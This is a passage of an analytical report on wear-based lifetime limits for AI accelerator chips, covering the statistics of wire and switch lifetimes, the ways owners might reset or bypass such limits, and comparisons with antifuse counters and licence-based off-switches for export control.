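An average lifetime does not determine either bound. Two timers could both average 36 months, one with a window of two months and the other with a window of four years. *Metrics for Lifetime Reliability* (Ramachandran, Adve and colleagues, 2006) makes a similar criticism of mean time to failure, the most common measure of chip reliability. A processor's service life is usually much shorter than that mean, so the mean is a poor guide to how reliable the processor will be during use.

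To be 95% confident from testing alone that fewer than 1% of chips outlast the maximum, a manufacturer would have to run about 300 chips and see none outlast it. Showing that fewer than one in a million do would take about three million chips, so any claim that strong has to rest on a statistical model.

### Adding lifetimes in sequence

Gupta and Kahng's chain of wires, in which each wire starts to wear out after the one before it has broken, narrows the window by averaging. Let each of *N* wires have a mean life μ and a standard deviation σ. If the lifetimes are independent, Gupta and Kahng give the chain's total life as:

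mean = Nμ

standard deviation = σ√N

As wires are added to the chain, the standard deviation of its lifetime grows more slowly than the mean, so the relative spread falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of wires. If 36 wires each last one month on average, with a standard deviation of half a month, the chain lasts 36 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months. The manufacturer could promise 29 months, and 1% of the chips would run for more than 43.

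The lifetimes of single wires vary too much to follow a bell curve exactly, because some would then be negative. The total of 36 independent lifetimes is still close to a bell curve. If single-wire lifetimes followed the lognormal distribution that engineers usually find for electromigration, both ends of the window would come about half a month later.

Halving the window takes four times as many wires. A chain of 144 wires, each lasting a quarter of a month on average with the same 50% relative spread, would have a standard deviation of 1.5 months. Using more uniform wires helps more. The aluminium wires that Dingari and Heskett simulated had a relative spread of about 20%, and a chain of 36 one-month wires with that spread would have a standard deviation of 1.2 months and a window of less than six months.

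### Why more wires do not cure a shared cause

Gupta and Kahng describe the wire lifetimes as "hopefully-independent". If the lifetimes are correlated, a chip whose first wire lasts unusually long will tend to have long-lasting wires throughout, and the errors no longer cancel out. With a correlation ρ between any two wires, the standard deviation of the total becomes:

standard deviation = σ√(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

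For the 36 wires above and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about 8.5 months instead of 3, so the limit is no sharper than four or five independent wires would give. If the totals still follow a bell curve, the window now runs from about 16 to 56 months.

The table shows the standard deviation, in months, of a 36-month limit made from different numbers of wires. The relative spread of a single wire is 50% throughout.

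| Wires in the chain | Independent | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 144 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 8.1 |

With a correlation of 0.2, increasing the number of wires from 36 to 1,000 reduces the error by less than half a month, and adding more wires can't bring it below 8 months.

Temperature alone could produce a correlation that large, because the wires on a chip share its surroundings and one degree near 105 °C changes a wire's life by about 7%. If the average temperatures of different chips had a standard deviation of three degrees, the correlation between wires on the same chip would be about 0.2. With a standard deviation of one degree, it would be about 0.02.

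Differences in a chip's average temperature over its whole life matter more than a hot week or a warm summer, which affects only the wires that are wearing out at the time. A cold spot in a data centre affects all of a chip's wires, as does a supply voltage that is always slightly low or a manufacturing variation that makes all the wires in a batch of chips a little thick.

Gupta and Kahng suggest spreading the wires across the chip and its metal layers and connecting them to different parts of the power supply grid. That would reduce correlation from local causes, but not from causes that affect every wire, such as a cold room. The designer has to remove those shared causes, for instance by heating the timer to a fixed temperature, or measure them and correct for them.

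An error in the designer's own model, by contrast, affects every chip equally. If the activation energy is wrong, the window may be as narrow as planned but come at the wrong time, off by years in some of the cases worked out earlier for accelerated tests.

### Waiting for a fraction of the parts to fail

For Gupta and Kahng's other option, in which many wires wear out side by side, the designer has to choose what fraction must fail before the chip stops. Their example is to wait until 99% of the wires have failed, which they treat as three standard deviations beyond the mean. (For a bell curve it is 2.3; three would correspond to 99.9%.)

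A designer would do better to set the threshold somewhere in the middle and choose wires with a longer average life than to wait for 99% of the wires to fail. The last wires to fail are outliers, so their timing is erratic. With 100 independent wires, the time at which half have failed varies by about an eighth of a single wire's standard deviation, and the time at which 99 have failed varies more than twice as much.

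A threshold works better when the parts fail after similar numbers of uses. The Weibull distribution, used earlier for fleets of GPUs, can describe lifetimes measured in uses as well as in hours. The share of parts that survive *x* uses is exp[−(x/η)^β], where the scale η is the number of uses that 37% of parts survive, whatever the shape β. When β is 8, the standard deviation of their lifetimes is about 15% of the mean.

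Real parts sometimes follow more than one curve. JPL's *Scaled CMOS Technology Reliability Users Guide* reports two populations in stress tests of memory chips. Scattered weak bits failed early with a shape of 1 (a constant failure rate), while the main group had a failure rate that increased over time. A timer made of many small parts might also contain some weak ones, and its threshold would have to allow for them.

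### Splitting a key among parts that fail

A circuit that counts failed wires must store the count, and Gupta and Kahng wanted to avoid counters. Secret sharing, a cryptographic method Adi Shamir published in 1979, can apply a threshold without one. It splits a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing.

For *k* = 2, the method uses a straight line. Let the secret be 7 and choose a slope at random, say 4. The line y = 7 + 4x passes through 11, 15 and 19 at x = 1, 2 and 3, and these three points are the shares. Any two of them determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, each with a different slope. For larger *k*, a curve with *k* coefficients replaces the line. Practical versions use remainders after division by a prime number so that fewer than *k* shares reveal nothing about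 the secret.

Suppose a chip needs a key to work and can read each share of the key only through a part that wears out. The chip can recover the key while at least *k* parts still work. Once fewer than *k* work, it can no longer recover the key, and no circuit has to count the failures for this to happen.

Take 100 shares behind parts with a scale of 10 uses and a shape of 8. On average, 65% of the parts survive 9 uses, 37% survive 10 and 12% survive 11. If the parts fail independently, the chance that the key is still available depends on *k* as follows.

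| Shares needed (*k*) | 9th use | 10th use | 11th use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.2% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 94% | 0.0001% |

If the key requires 30 shares, it is usually available for the tenth use and almost never for the eleventh. Requiring 25 instead makes the tenth use nearly certain and leaves only about one chance in 5,600 of an eleventh. The individual parts are much less predictable, since the middle 98% of them last from about 6 to 12 uses.

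The scheme also tolerates a few weak parts. If five of the 100 fail immediately and 25 shares are needed, the chance of a tenth use falls from 99.6% to about 99%.

### "Lemonade from Lemons"

*Lemonade from Lemons* (Deng, Feldman and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build security hardware on this principle. The hardware uses nanoelectromechanical (NEMS) switches, which are microscopic mechanical switches that close by moving into contact. The design combines secret sharing with other techniques, including parallel switches, replicated modules and Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundant data so that a message can be recovered even if some of its pieces are lost.

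Deng and colleagues' main example is a phone. Someone who logs in up to 50 times a day for five years needs at most 91,250 logins. If every login has to pass through hardware that wears out after about that many uses, a thief gets no more guesses than that at the password. They calculate that this leaves even a professional password cracker a negligible chance against passwords of eight or more characters. For an owner who logs in more often, the phone could have several copies of the hardware and re-encrypt its storage periodically. Ten copies would allow 500 logins a day.

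The paper examines three applications: a limited-use connection, a limited-use targeting system, and one-time pads (encryption keys that must never be reused). For the connection, redundant encoding cuts the number of switches from 4 billion to about 800,000, a factor of 5,000. If those 800,000 switches are for the 91,250 logins, that is about nine switches per login.

Deng and colleagues attribute the saving to a change from exponential to linear sensitivity to variation between devices. To see how such a difference can arise, suppose a simpler design uses no shares and puts identical switches in parallel, so that the key is available while any switch still works. The limit then depends on when the last switch fails, and the number still working falls exponentially with use.

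With a scale of 10 and a shape of 8, the designer would need about 16,000 parallel switches to be 99% sure of one use and 99% sure that the next would fail. Secret sharing would need only about 60. If the switches were more variable, with a shape of 4, the parallel design would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ and secret sharing about 260.

These results, like those of Deng and colleagues, start from assumed wear distributions. NEMS switches are also not a standard part of chips. Yazdanshenas, Khaleghi and colleagues (2016), in *Designing Low Power and Durable Digital Blocks Using Shadow Nanoelectromechanical Relays*, say that limited endurance has kept them out of wide use. A use limit relies on that limited endurance, but chipmakers have little reason to adopt switches that wear out for anything else. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) still describes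 the technology as emerging.

Secret sharing, like averaging, does not protect against errors that have a shared cause. If every switch on a chip lasts 10% longer than expected, the scale rises from 10 uses to 11, and the eleventh use becomes as likely as the tenth was meant to be. Other schemes that turn weak odds into near-certainty can also be trusted only if errors are independent. *Inspection Resistant Memory* (2012), for example, describes a way of coding stored data so that an attacker who misreads only 5% of the bits he inspects would still learn nothing, with a probability of 99.9999999999%.

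### From uses of a key to hours of computation

Deng and colleagues limit how many times a key can be used, whereas an accelerator's limit is on how long it runs. A session limit, which Gupta and Kahng considered trivial to build, is one way to connect the two. The accelerator would recover its key at start-up, work for an hour, then erase the key and have to recover it again. Three years of continuous operation would take 26,280 uses of the key, or about 230,000 switches at nine per use.

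The chip could divide this total among 2,628 groups of 100 shares, using up one group before starting the next. With 25 shares needed in each group, the calculation above gives an average of 26,269 hours for the chip. The standard deviation would be between three and four hours, because the groups' small errors also average out. Almost all the remaining uncertainty would come from causes that affect all the parts together. If every part on a chip lasted 10% longer than planned, for example, the chip would reach its limit about 2,600 hours (three and a half months) later.

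Counting uses may reduce some of those causes. A switch that moves only once an hour wears mainly when it moves, so its life may depend less on how hot the chip runs in between. A mechanical switch's contacts can also deteriorate or stick for other reasons. Nobody seems to have tested use counting as a way to limit accelerators.

A designer could instead put the shares behind wires that carry current whenever the chip is on. This would set the limit directly in powered-on hours, without a session clock. Suppose there are 100 independent wires, their lifetimes have a scale of 36 months and a shape of 8, and 30 shares are needed to recover the key. The key would then become unrecoverable after about 37 months, with a standard deviation of just over half a month. This design would use Gupta and Kahng's threshold idea without the counter, but the wires would again be exposed to the temperature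 of the whole chip.

The amount of computing done in an hour of operation also varies. The session ends on time whether the accelerator has been training a model at full speed or waiting for data, and if the power fails after ten minutes, the owner loses the other fifty. Shorter sessions would lose less time to power failures but wear out more parts. With six-minute sessions, three years of operation would take 262,800 uses and about 2.3 million switches.

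The biggest difference is that an accelerator's owner is the likely attacker, while a phone's owner gains nothing by copying the storage key. The accelerator recovers the key at every session, and if its owner can read it once, he can keep using it after the parts have worn out. The designer would have to keep the key out of the owner's reach or use a different key for each session, which would need many more parts.

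## Can a wear-based limit be reset, slowed or bypassed?

An owner who wants to run an accelerator past its limit can work on the chip in private. They could try to reset the record of use, slow the wear, keep the trigger from stopping the chip, or replace the part that holds the record. Nobody seems to have tested a complete wear-based limit against any of these attacks, so the evidence comes from studies of its parts and from related designs for securing AI chips.

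### Who would attack, and at what scale

Some security designs for AI chips are not meant to stop this attacker. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes an on-chip monitor against attacks that flip bits in a model. It excludes invasive attacks, such as probing the chip's internal wires, on the grounds that they defeat any hardware that is not tamper-resistant.

O'Gara and colleagues use three categories of attacker from CNAS. Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and are keen to avoid discovery, covert attackers spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery, and open attackers spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. Someone running smuggled chips offline is closest to an open attacker, because no inspector will look at the chips. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. That standard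 suits a data centre that inspectors can visit, but it would do little about a smuggled chip.

The risk of a bypass also depends on the attacker's resources. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret non-state project with about $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. He treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds as a harder case. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a firm trying to cheat a domestic regulator would have to rely on a few trusted employees, and perhaps a few chips it could report as lost, while a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert attack and thousands to an open one.

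A large attacker can spread the cost of research over many chips. If an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* to carry out on each chip, and the attacker has *N* chips, then:

cost per chip = F/N + c

Suppose a bypass has a fixed cost *F* of $10 million and a cost *c* of $500 for each chip. A firm with eight chips would pay about $1.25 million per chip, and a state with 50,000 would pay $700. If *c* were $50,000, the state would pay $50,200 per chip. A defence against a state therefore has to make the work on each chip expensive. Petrie and Aarne point out that defenders have an advantage here, because someone who wants computing power has to unlock thousands of devices, while a thief who wants secret data may need to break into only one.

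### Restoring the record

A count in flash memory is easy to restore to an earlier value in principle, because the memory is meant to be rewritten. An owner could also make the chip lose counts by cutting the power at the right moment. To prevent this, O'Gara and colleagues suggest either adding a capacitor with enough energy for one last save or having the chip round the count up every time it starts. The memory would still be rewritable with either method, so the count could still be restored.

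Transistor ageing is harder to undo, but part of it reverses when the chip is unpowered. Williams and colleagues left aged microcontrollers unpowered at room temperature for six weeks, then tested again whether they could tell used chips from new ones. Accuracy fell by only about 7%. They expected almost no further recovery after the first day.

Healing would affect a timer more than it affected this test, because a timer has to measure how long a chip has run, not just whether it has been used. If the threshold shift grows with the sixth root of time, losing 10% of the shift leaves 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the recorded time. A chip with three years of use would look as if it had run for 1.6 years. The owner might not keep all of this reduction, since the defects that emptied during the rest may refill quickly once the chip is back in use.

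Baking reverses much more of the wear, but the 350 °C that nearly restored Grasser and colleagues' transistors would melt the solder in a packaged accelerator. An attacker would risk destroying the chip unless he could heat only the timer. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) describes ways to counteract ageing as too slow and expensive for counterfeiters, especially those selling cheap chips. An accelerator is worth far more, so its owner could justify spending more time and money.

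A completely broken wire is harder to repair than an aged transistor. Reversing the current can push atoms back while the wire still conducts, but no current flows across a full gap, so the attacker would have to add metal. This is a reason to design the timer to trigger only when the wire breaks completely. Kim, Tan and colleagues' design triggers at a resistance change of about 10%, when the damage may still be partly reversible.

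An insulator that has broken down is similarly hard to restore. Antifuses use this kind of damage to store data permanently. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues note in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) that depositing electrons does not reset an antifuse. They leave open whether an automated focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and deposit material on a chip, could repair antifuses quickly. Placing the antifuses far from the chip's surface would make such repairs harder.

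| Record of use | What would restore it | Possible without editing the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Count in flash memory | Rewriting the stored value | Yes |
| Charge leaking from a floating gate | Recharging the gate | Yes, unless the design blocks it |
| Threshold shift from BTI | Rest for part of it, heat and a suitable voltage for most | Yes, in part |
| Threshold shift from hot carriers | Not rest; the effect of heat would need testing | Unclear |
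| Partly worn wire | Reverse current, or heat without current | Yes, in part |
| Fully open wire | New metal across the gap | No |
| Broken-down insulator | Cutting or isolating the conducting path | No |

A fully open wire or a broken-down insulator is therefore the most secure record. But a circuit still has to read it and signal that the chip has expired. An attacker who can permanently hold that signal at "not expired" doesn't need to repair the wire or insulator.

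### Slowing the wear

An owner can prevent damage instead of undoing it. Cooling is probably the cheapest way to do this at scale, because cooling a room protects every chip in it without work on individual chips. In the earlier example, cooling a wire by 20 degrees made it last 4.7 times as long. Cooling would also be good for the rest of the chip.

The heating that Gupta and Kahng propose would compensate for this only while it kept the wire at its design temperature. A wire designed for 105 °C would last about 2.1 times as long at 95 °C. The chip would therefore need to measure the timer's temperature and stop running when it was too low, so an attacker could also target the temperature sensor.

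O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar problem with clocks that keep calendar time, which an attacker might slow by changing the surroundings or interfering with the power supply. They suggest correcting continuously for temperature and pressure, and perhaps deleting the chip's keys if the sensors give abnormal readings. These are research suggestions, and Gupta and Kahng's temperature compensation is also only a sketch. The silicon odometer's paired oscillators do not solve the problem either, because they cancel the effect of temperature on the reading but not on the aging itself, which is slower in the cold.

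Reducing the current through a timer wire also slows its wear. One possible defence is to power an essential circuit through the wire. Reducing the current would then deprive that circuit of power, and the circuit would stop when the wire broke, without needing a separate trigger. However, the current would vary with the workload, making the limit less predictable, and an attacker could still try to power the circuit from another source.

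Designs that record use by damaging a part on command have a different weakness, which is that they often need a high voltage to do the damage. You and Gu's latches need a charge pump to produce it, as do many antifuses. Petrie notes that an attacker may be able to disable the external voltage source that antifuses need, and the chip would then keep working but stop recording. The chip could check that each write had succeeded and stop if it had not. Natural wear needs no high-voltage source, though it still needs an ordinary current or voltage.

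Some kinds of wear are harder to slow without also slowing the accelerator. If the accelerator's main clock drove a timer based on hot-carrier damage, the timer would wear roughly in proportion to the number of clock cycles, so slowing the clock to preserve the timer would also slow computation. Temperature and voltage would still affect how much damage each cycle does. A limit that counts sessions with mechanical switches would need a trustworthy clock to determine when each session ends.

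### Cutting off the trigger

In the simplest design, one trigger sends one signal to one disabling circuit. An attacker who finds the connection can bypass the limit with a single edit to each chip. Petrie's design for a licence-based off-switch addresses this by putting thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and prevents it from running without authorisation.

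Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Petrie suggests placing the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that trying to edit one could damage the other. If each edit succeeds with probability *q* and any failure ruins the chip, the chance that *k* independent edits all succeed is *q*ᵏ.

| Success rate per edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
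|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The work also takes time. If each edit took an hour, making 1,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips would occupy one machine for about 1,140 years. One edit per chip would take just over a year. These estimates assume the attacker must bypass each block separately. An attacker could avoid the edits altogether by running a program that uses only parts of the chip without blocks, so Petrie calls for audits to check that several blocks guard every path.

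An attacker might also try to make the blocks malfunction briefly with a laser or a sudden change in voltage. Petrie considers such glitches unreliable even against one circuit, and proposes varying the timing of the checks so that a single pulse cannot disrupt every check. But blocks of the same design may share a weakness, so he recommends putting several block designs on each chip, just as Gupta and Kahng recommend using several wear mechanisms.

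Another problem with spreading wear-based triggers across a chip is that they would expire at different times, whereas Petrie's blocks can all expire together when a licence runs out. If a chip had 1,000 independent triggers, each with an average life of 36 months and a standard deviation of 3 months, the first would typically expire after about 26 months. Only about 23 would have expired by 30 months, so an attacker could gain almost four months with 23 edits.

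The triggers could vote on when to stop the chip so that all the blocks stop together, but an attacker could then target the votes or the signal that carries the result. Distributing the triggers also doesn't protect against cooling, which slows them all at once.

Petrie's other defence is the small size of the circuits. AI accelerators have features smaller than most common focused ion beams can resolve. This protection would be weaker for a wire timer in the chip's upper metal layers, where the wires are larger. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that ion beams and scanning electron microscopes are getting cheaper. They add that a chip's complexity makes it harder for an attacker to find the right circuit and for a defender to find a hidden alteration.

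Petrie reports no prototype or attack test, so the case for distributed blocks is based on reasoning about how much work an attacker would have to do. Ansari points out that the blocks have no single protective boundary and are physically exposed across the chip. Concentrating the controls in one processor inside an enclosure would make them easier to protect but create a single point of failure.

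### Replacing the part that holds the record

If the timer were a separate component on the circuit board, an owner could swap it for a new one, much as someone could have repaired Titan's corroded resistors. Rebuilding computing hardware on an industrial scale is realistic. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI data centres.

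One proposed defence against replacing the timer is to pair the components, so that each one checks the others' identities and does not work in a new combination. Putting a wear-based timer on the accelerator chip itself is simpler, because the owner cannot replace the timer without replacing the circuits he wants to use. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that someone could divert accelerators before the manufacturer adds a separate security processor, but that this is harder if both are part of the same chip. Where an accelerator combines several computing chips in one package, each chip would need its own timer or a secure pairing with the others.

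### Enclosures that detect a break-in

A single enclosure could protect the timer, the circuit that reads it and the circuit that disables the accelerator. One type has a conductive mesh in its walls, and cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. In response to an attack, the device can erase its keys or permanently disable the accelerator.

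Tamper-resistant enclosures have the longest practical record of these defences, although mostly on other hardware. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale from IBM and Private Machines with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken those four, but an older IBM device had been broken. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne judged that states likely could. Neither team could estimate the cost of opening each device, which would determine whether a state could afford to open 50,000 of them.

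The rated devices protect cryptographic processors, which give off much less heat than AI accelerators. Petrie and colleagues calculated the temperature difference across a copper enclosure 2 centimetres thick as:

temperature difference = (power × thickness) / (area × thermal conductivity)

For a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres, this gives a temperature difference of about 42 °C, so the chip reaches 62 °C if the outside stays at 20 °C. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, and by the same calculation a chip of that power and the same area would reach 93 °C. Other options are to let air through a metal foam that blocks tools, or to circulate liquid inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

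*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tested another kind of sensor, which sends radio waves through the enclosure and detects changes in how they travel. An attacker who tried to jam the signal would also set off the tamper response. In the experiments, though, the measuring equipment was outside the enclosure, where an attacker could reach it, and a real device would need it inside. Petrie and Aarne add that the tests used only metal probes.

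False alarms could be expensive. If each accelerator had its own enclosure, and each enclosure destroyed its accelerator in a false alarm once every 100 years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would lose 100 accelerators a year. An enclosure around several accelerators is probably faster to develop, but a single break-in would expose all of them, and staff could not open it to repair a failed accelerator.

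The sensors also need power while the chip is in storage or being shipped to a customer. A battery can supply it, and the device can treat a loss of battery power as an attack. A wear-based limit is simple partly because its record survives without power, and adding a battery makes it less simple.

Another option is to derive a key from small manufacturing differences in the enclosure's mesh. Opening the enclosure changes those differences and destroys the key, even when the power is off. The accelerator could use the key to decrypt firmware it needs to start. Petrie and Aarne point out that reconstructing the key may take seconds, too slow to respond to some attacks while the chip is running, and that an attacker might read the key from the circuits as the chip uses it. They also note that if the encrypted firmware is the same on every chip, a single leaked decrypted copy could unlock them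 all.

O'Gara and colleagues report that researchers have not yet extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on the kind of chips used to train AI. Much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use far less power than AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with reprogrammable chips if AI chip designers will not cooperate.

### How long an attacker has

A lifetime limit should give attackers less time, which O'Gara and colleagues see as a security benefit of short-lived chips. But a limit on powered use may not, because an owner with 50,000 chips could experiment on 100 of them and keep the rest unused in storage.

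He would also still have the expired chips. If the disabling circuit only cut off their power or clock, a bypass discovered five years later could bring them all back. Varying the design from chip to chip would mean that a bypass worked on only some of them, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest building important parts from reconfigurable logic to allow this.

An accelerator would be harder to revive if reaching the limit destroyed essential parts of it. Petrie and colleagues propose placing thousands or millions of one-time memory bits across the accelerator. Setting a bit would stop a nearby component, such as a multiplier, from working. Capacitors beside the bits could supply the energy to set them, even if the owner cut the main power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats permanent disablement as an optional response to tampering, but a wear-based limit could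 also trigger it. An attacker would then have to repair or bypass damage throughout the chip. However, a trigger that fired too early would permanently destroy a working accelerator.

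## How does a wear-based limit compare with counters and licences?

A chip can stop on schedule without wearing out. It could count its days of use in memory that nobody can rewrite, or it could need a new operating licence every few days. Both options rely on more familiar engineering than a wear-based timer, so the timer is worth developing only if it has some advantage over them. Chipmakers would also have to agree to build it or be required to by law.

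### Counting days in antifuses

Suppose a chip writes one antifuse bit for each day of operation and stops when no blank bits remain. A three-year limit takes 1,095 bits, and the manufacturer can shorten it to two years by writing 365 of them before sale. Cooling the chip does not slow the count.

An owner could avoid using up the allowance by cutting the power just before each write, as with a count in flash memory. Writing each day's bit at the start of the day prevents this, but a chip that crashes and restarts five times in one day then loses five extra days. Using one bit per hour reduces the loss. A three-year limit would then take about 26,000 bits, and 200 restarts would use up at most 200 extra hours, or about eight days.

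Petrie includes an antifuse counter in one version of his embedded off-switch, though for a different purpose. The counter gives each licence a new number, so nobody can use the same licence twice. He calculates that 2,000 bits per security block would cover daily licences over five years. As with other antifuse designs, an owner may be able to cut off the high voltage that each write needs.

### Licences checked by firmware

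Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip's hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed adding a licence check to the firmware of existing AI chips through an update. He thought this might take less than a year for chips with three fairly common security features:

- **Firmware verification**, so that the chip runs only firmware approved by its maker.
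- **Rollback protection**, so that the owner cannot reinstall an older version without the licence check.
- **Secure non-volatile memory** for the chip's records.

Some of what a licensing scheme needs already exists. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks at startup that its firmware is signed. Ansari also describes a version of the scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers.

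Firmware is easier to change than circuits, but it concentrates the protection in a few places that a skilled attacker can target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware licensing as a supplement to export controls, and aims only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Petrie presented his firmware design as a first step towards more secure hardware, since both would need the same laws and process for approving licences.

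### Off-switches spread through the chip

Petrie's 2025 design moves the licence check into the security blocks spread throughout the chip. Each block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the operation it controls does not run.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
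3. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops again.

Each licence uses a new random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. An attacker who reads the public key out of the chip can't use it to forge a licence, because the key can only check signatures. The allowance is measured in operations, not hours, so an idle chip uses very little of it.

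The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. If licences last for days, operators have time to restore a broken connection, and in an emergency someone could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device. But each request sends out about 10 kilobytes of data, and Petrie expects some operators of isolated data centres to worry that the channel could leak secrets.

The arrangement also depends on the issuer's private key. Anyone who stole it could license chips without limit, and if every copy were lost, the chips would be permanently useless. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in different places, requiring several parties to approve each use of the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

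### How the four compare

| | Wear-based timer | Antifuse counter | Firmware licences | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and connection | Neither | Neither | An authority and a way to deliver licences | An authority and a way to deliver licences |
| Secrets on the chip | None, unless the design wears out a key | None | Depends on the chip's security hardware | None in the main design |
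| Precision | Typically months; shifts with temperature | One counting period, plus losses from restarts | Set by the length of the licence | Counts operations |
| Renewal | No | No, once the bits run out | Yes | Yes |
| Early revocation | No | No | Yes, by refusing the next licence | Yes, by refusing the next licence |
| Telling permitted from forbidden use | No | No | Only through the issuer's decisions | Same; workload checks are a possible extension |
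| When unpowered | Keeps its record, though transistor damage partly heals | Keeps its record | Can keep its record in secure memory | Loses its allowance and needs a new licence |
| Added area | About 0.01% of a small chip in one simulated design | 1,095 bits for three years of daily records | Little or none on suitable chips | About 0.5% of an H100 |
| Maturity | Simulations and separate test circuits | Known type of memory; untested as a limit on accelerators | Design for existing chips | Design on paper |

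The largest practical difference is how quickly each method can stop a stolen chip. With daily licences, an authority that learns of the theft can refuse the next licence, and the chip stops within about a day. With a three-year wear limit, a chip stolen when new runs for three years of powered use. If thieves take chips of all ages evenly, the average stolen chip has a year and a half left.

Stockpiling chips does not use up a wear-based timer or an antifuse counter. Petrie's blocks, however, lose their permission when the power goes off, so a stockpiled chip that uses them will not work until someone licenses it again.

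None of the four mechanisms can detect dangerous work on its own. A licence issuer can refuse a customer it distrusts, but once it issues a licence, the basic off-switch permits any computation. Petrie suggests that licences in later versions could cover only particular models or approved workloads.

Unlike a wear-based limit, however, a licence requires trust in whoever issues it. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept a foreign authority that could switch off their computers. A built-in expiry date gives nobody that power after the sale. It would also keep working if the licensing authority closed, changed its policy or was captured by another government.

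An antifuse counter shares those advantages, is more precise, and is not affected by cold. The remaining technical advantage of wear is fairly narrow. Ordinary operation causes the damage, so the timer doesn't need a separate circuit to control when a bit is written. It is not clear that this makes a wear-based timer harder to defeat.

### Wear as a backstop to licences

A licensing system can fail for many chips at once. If someone steals the private key or finds a way to forge its signatures, every chip that accepts those signatures can keep running. Petrie builds the public key into the circuits so that nobody can alter it, but this also prevents anyone from replacing it on chips already sold. A wear-based limit would still eventually stop those chips.

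Petrie recommends that some security blocks work without cryptography, in case an attacker can break it. In his example, each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the issuer has a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 of the bits at random, and the issuer has to supply their values. An attacker who had recorded 100 licences might know half the secret, and would then need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge a licence, which takes about a year at one guess per second. A wear-based timer would need neither cryptography nor a shared secret, so it would add a different kind of protection.

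A timer used as a backstop would also not need to be very precise. If its average life were seven years, with the same relative spread as the chain of 36 wires in the earlier example (about 8%), 99% of chips would last at least 5.6 years and 99% would stop by 8.4 years. Few commercial owners would lose much, because most would have replaced their chips by then. If the timer were the only limit, however, smugglers would still get most of a chip's useful life.

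The two mechanisms need to be independent. If they are, an attacker with a 10% chance of bypassing the licences and a 30% chance of bypassing the timer has a 3% chance of bypassing both. If both send their signals through the same disabling circuit, one edit might defeat both, and the timer would add almost no protection.

An antifuse counter could be the backstop instead. In the version of Petrie's block that numbers its licences, even a forged licence uses up a bit. If the block stopped when its 2,000 bits ran out, it would accept at most 2,000 licences, enough for about five and a half years at one a day. The block would also have to cap how much use each licence grants, since a thief with the private key could otherwise sign one licence for an enormous amount of use.

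Wear therefore looks more useful as a backup to a licensing system than on its own. But a designer already building Petrie's blocks would probably try the antifuse limit first, because it needs little extra circuitry and the operating time it allows is easier to set. Wear would be worth adding if tests showed that attackers could reliably stop the antifuse writes.

### What manufacturers would gain and lose

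Gupta and Kahng expected manufacturers to benefit from smaller guardbands and from selling hardware by the hour. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the guardband savings for a current accelerator. A manufacturer could sell hours more easily with licences, because a customer who wanted more hours could buy a new licence, whereas a worn-out timer would require a new chip. Cloud companies already rent out accelerators by the hour without changing the hardware.

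Access to export markets might be a stronger incentive. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that a licensing mechanism could let manufacturers sell chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. A government could also allow such sales for chips with a limited lifetime, but the buyer could use them for anything until they expired.

Buyers would pay less for a chip that expires. Suppose an accelerator's income falls by 30% each year. Over six years, the last three would bring in about a quarter of the total income, which a three-year limit would remove. The loss in profit would be smaller, because electricity and maintenance take a larger share of an old chip's income. Chips would also be harder to resell, since buyers would need a reliable way to check how much of the allowance was left.

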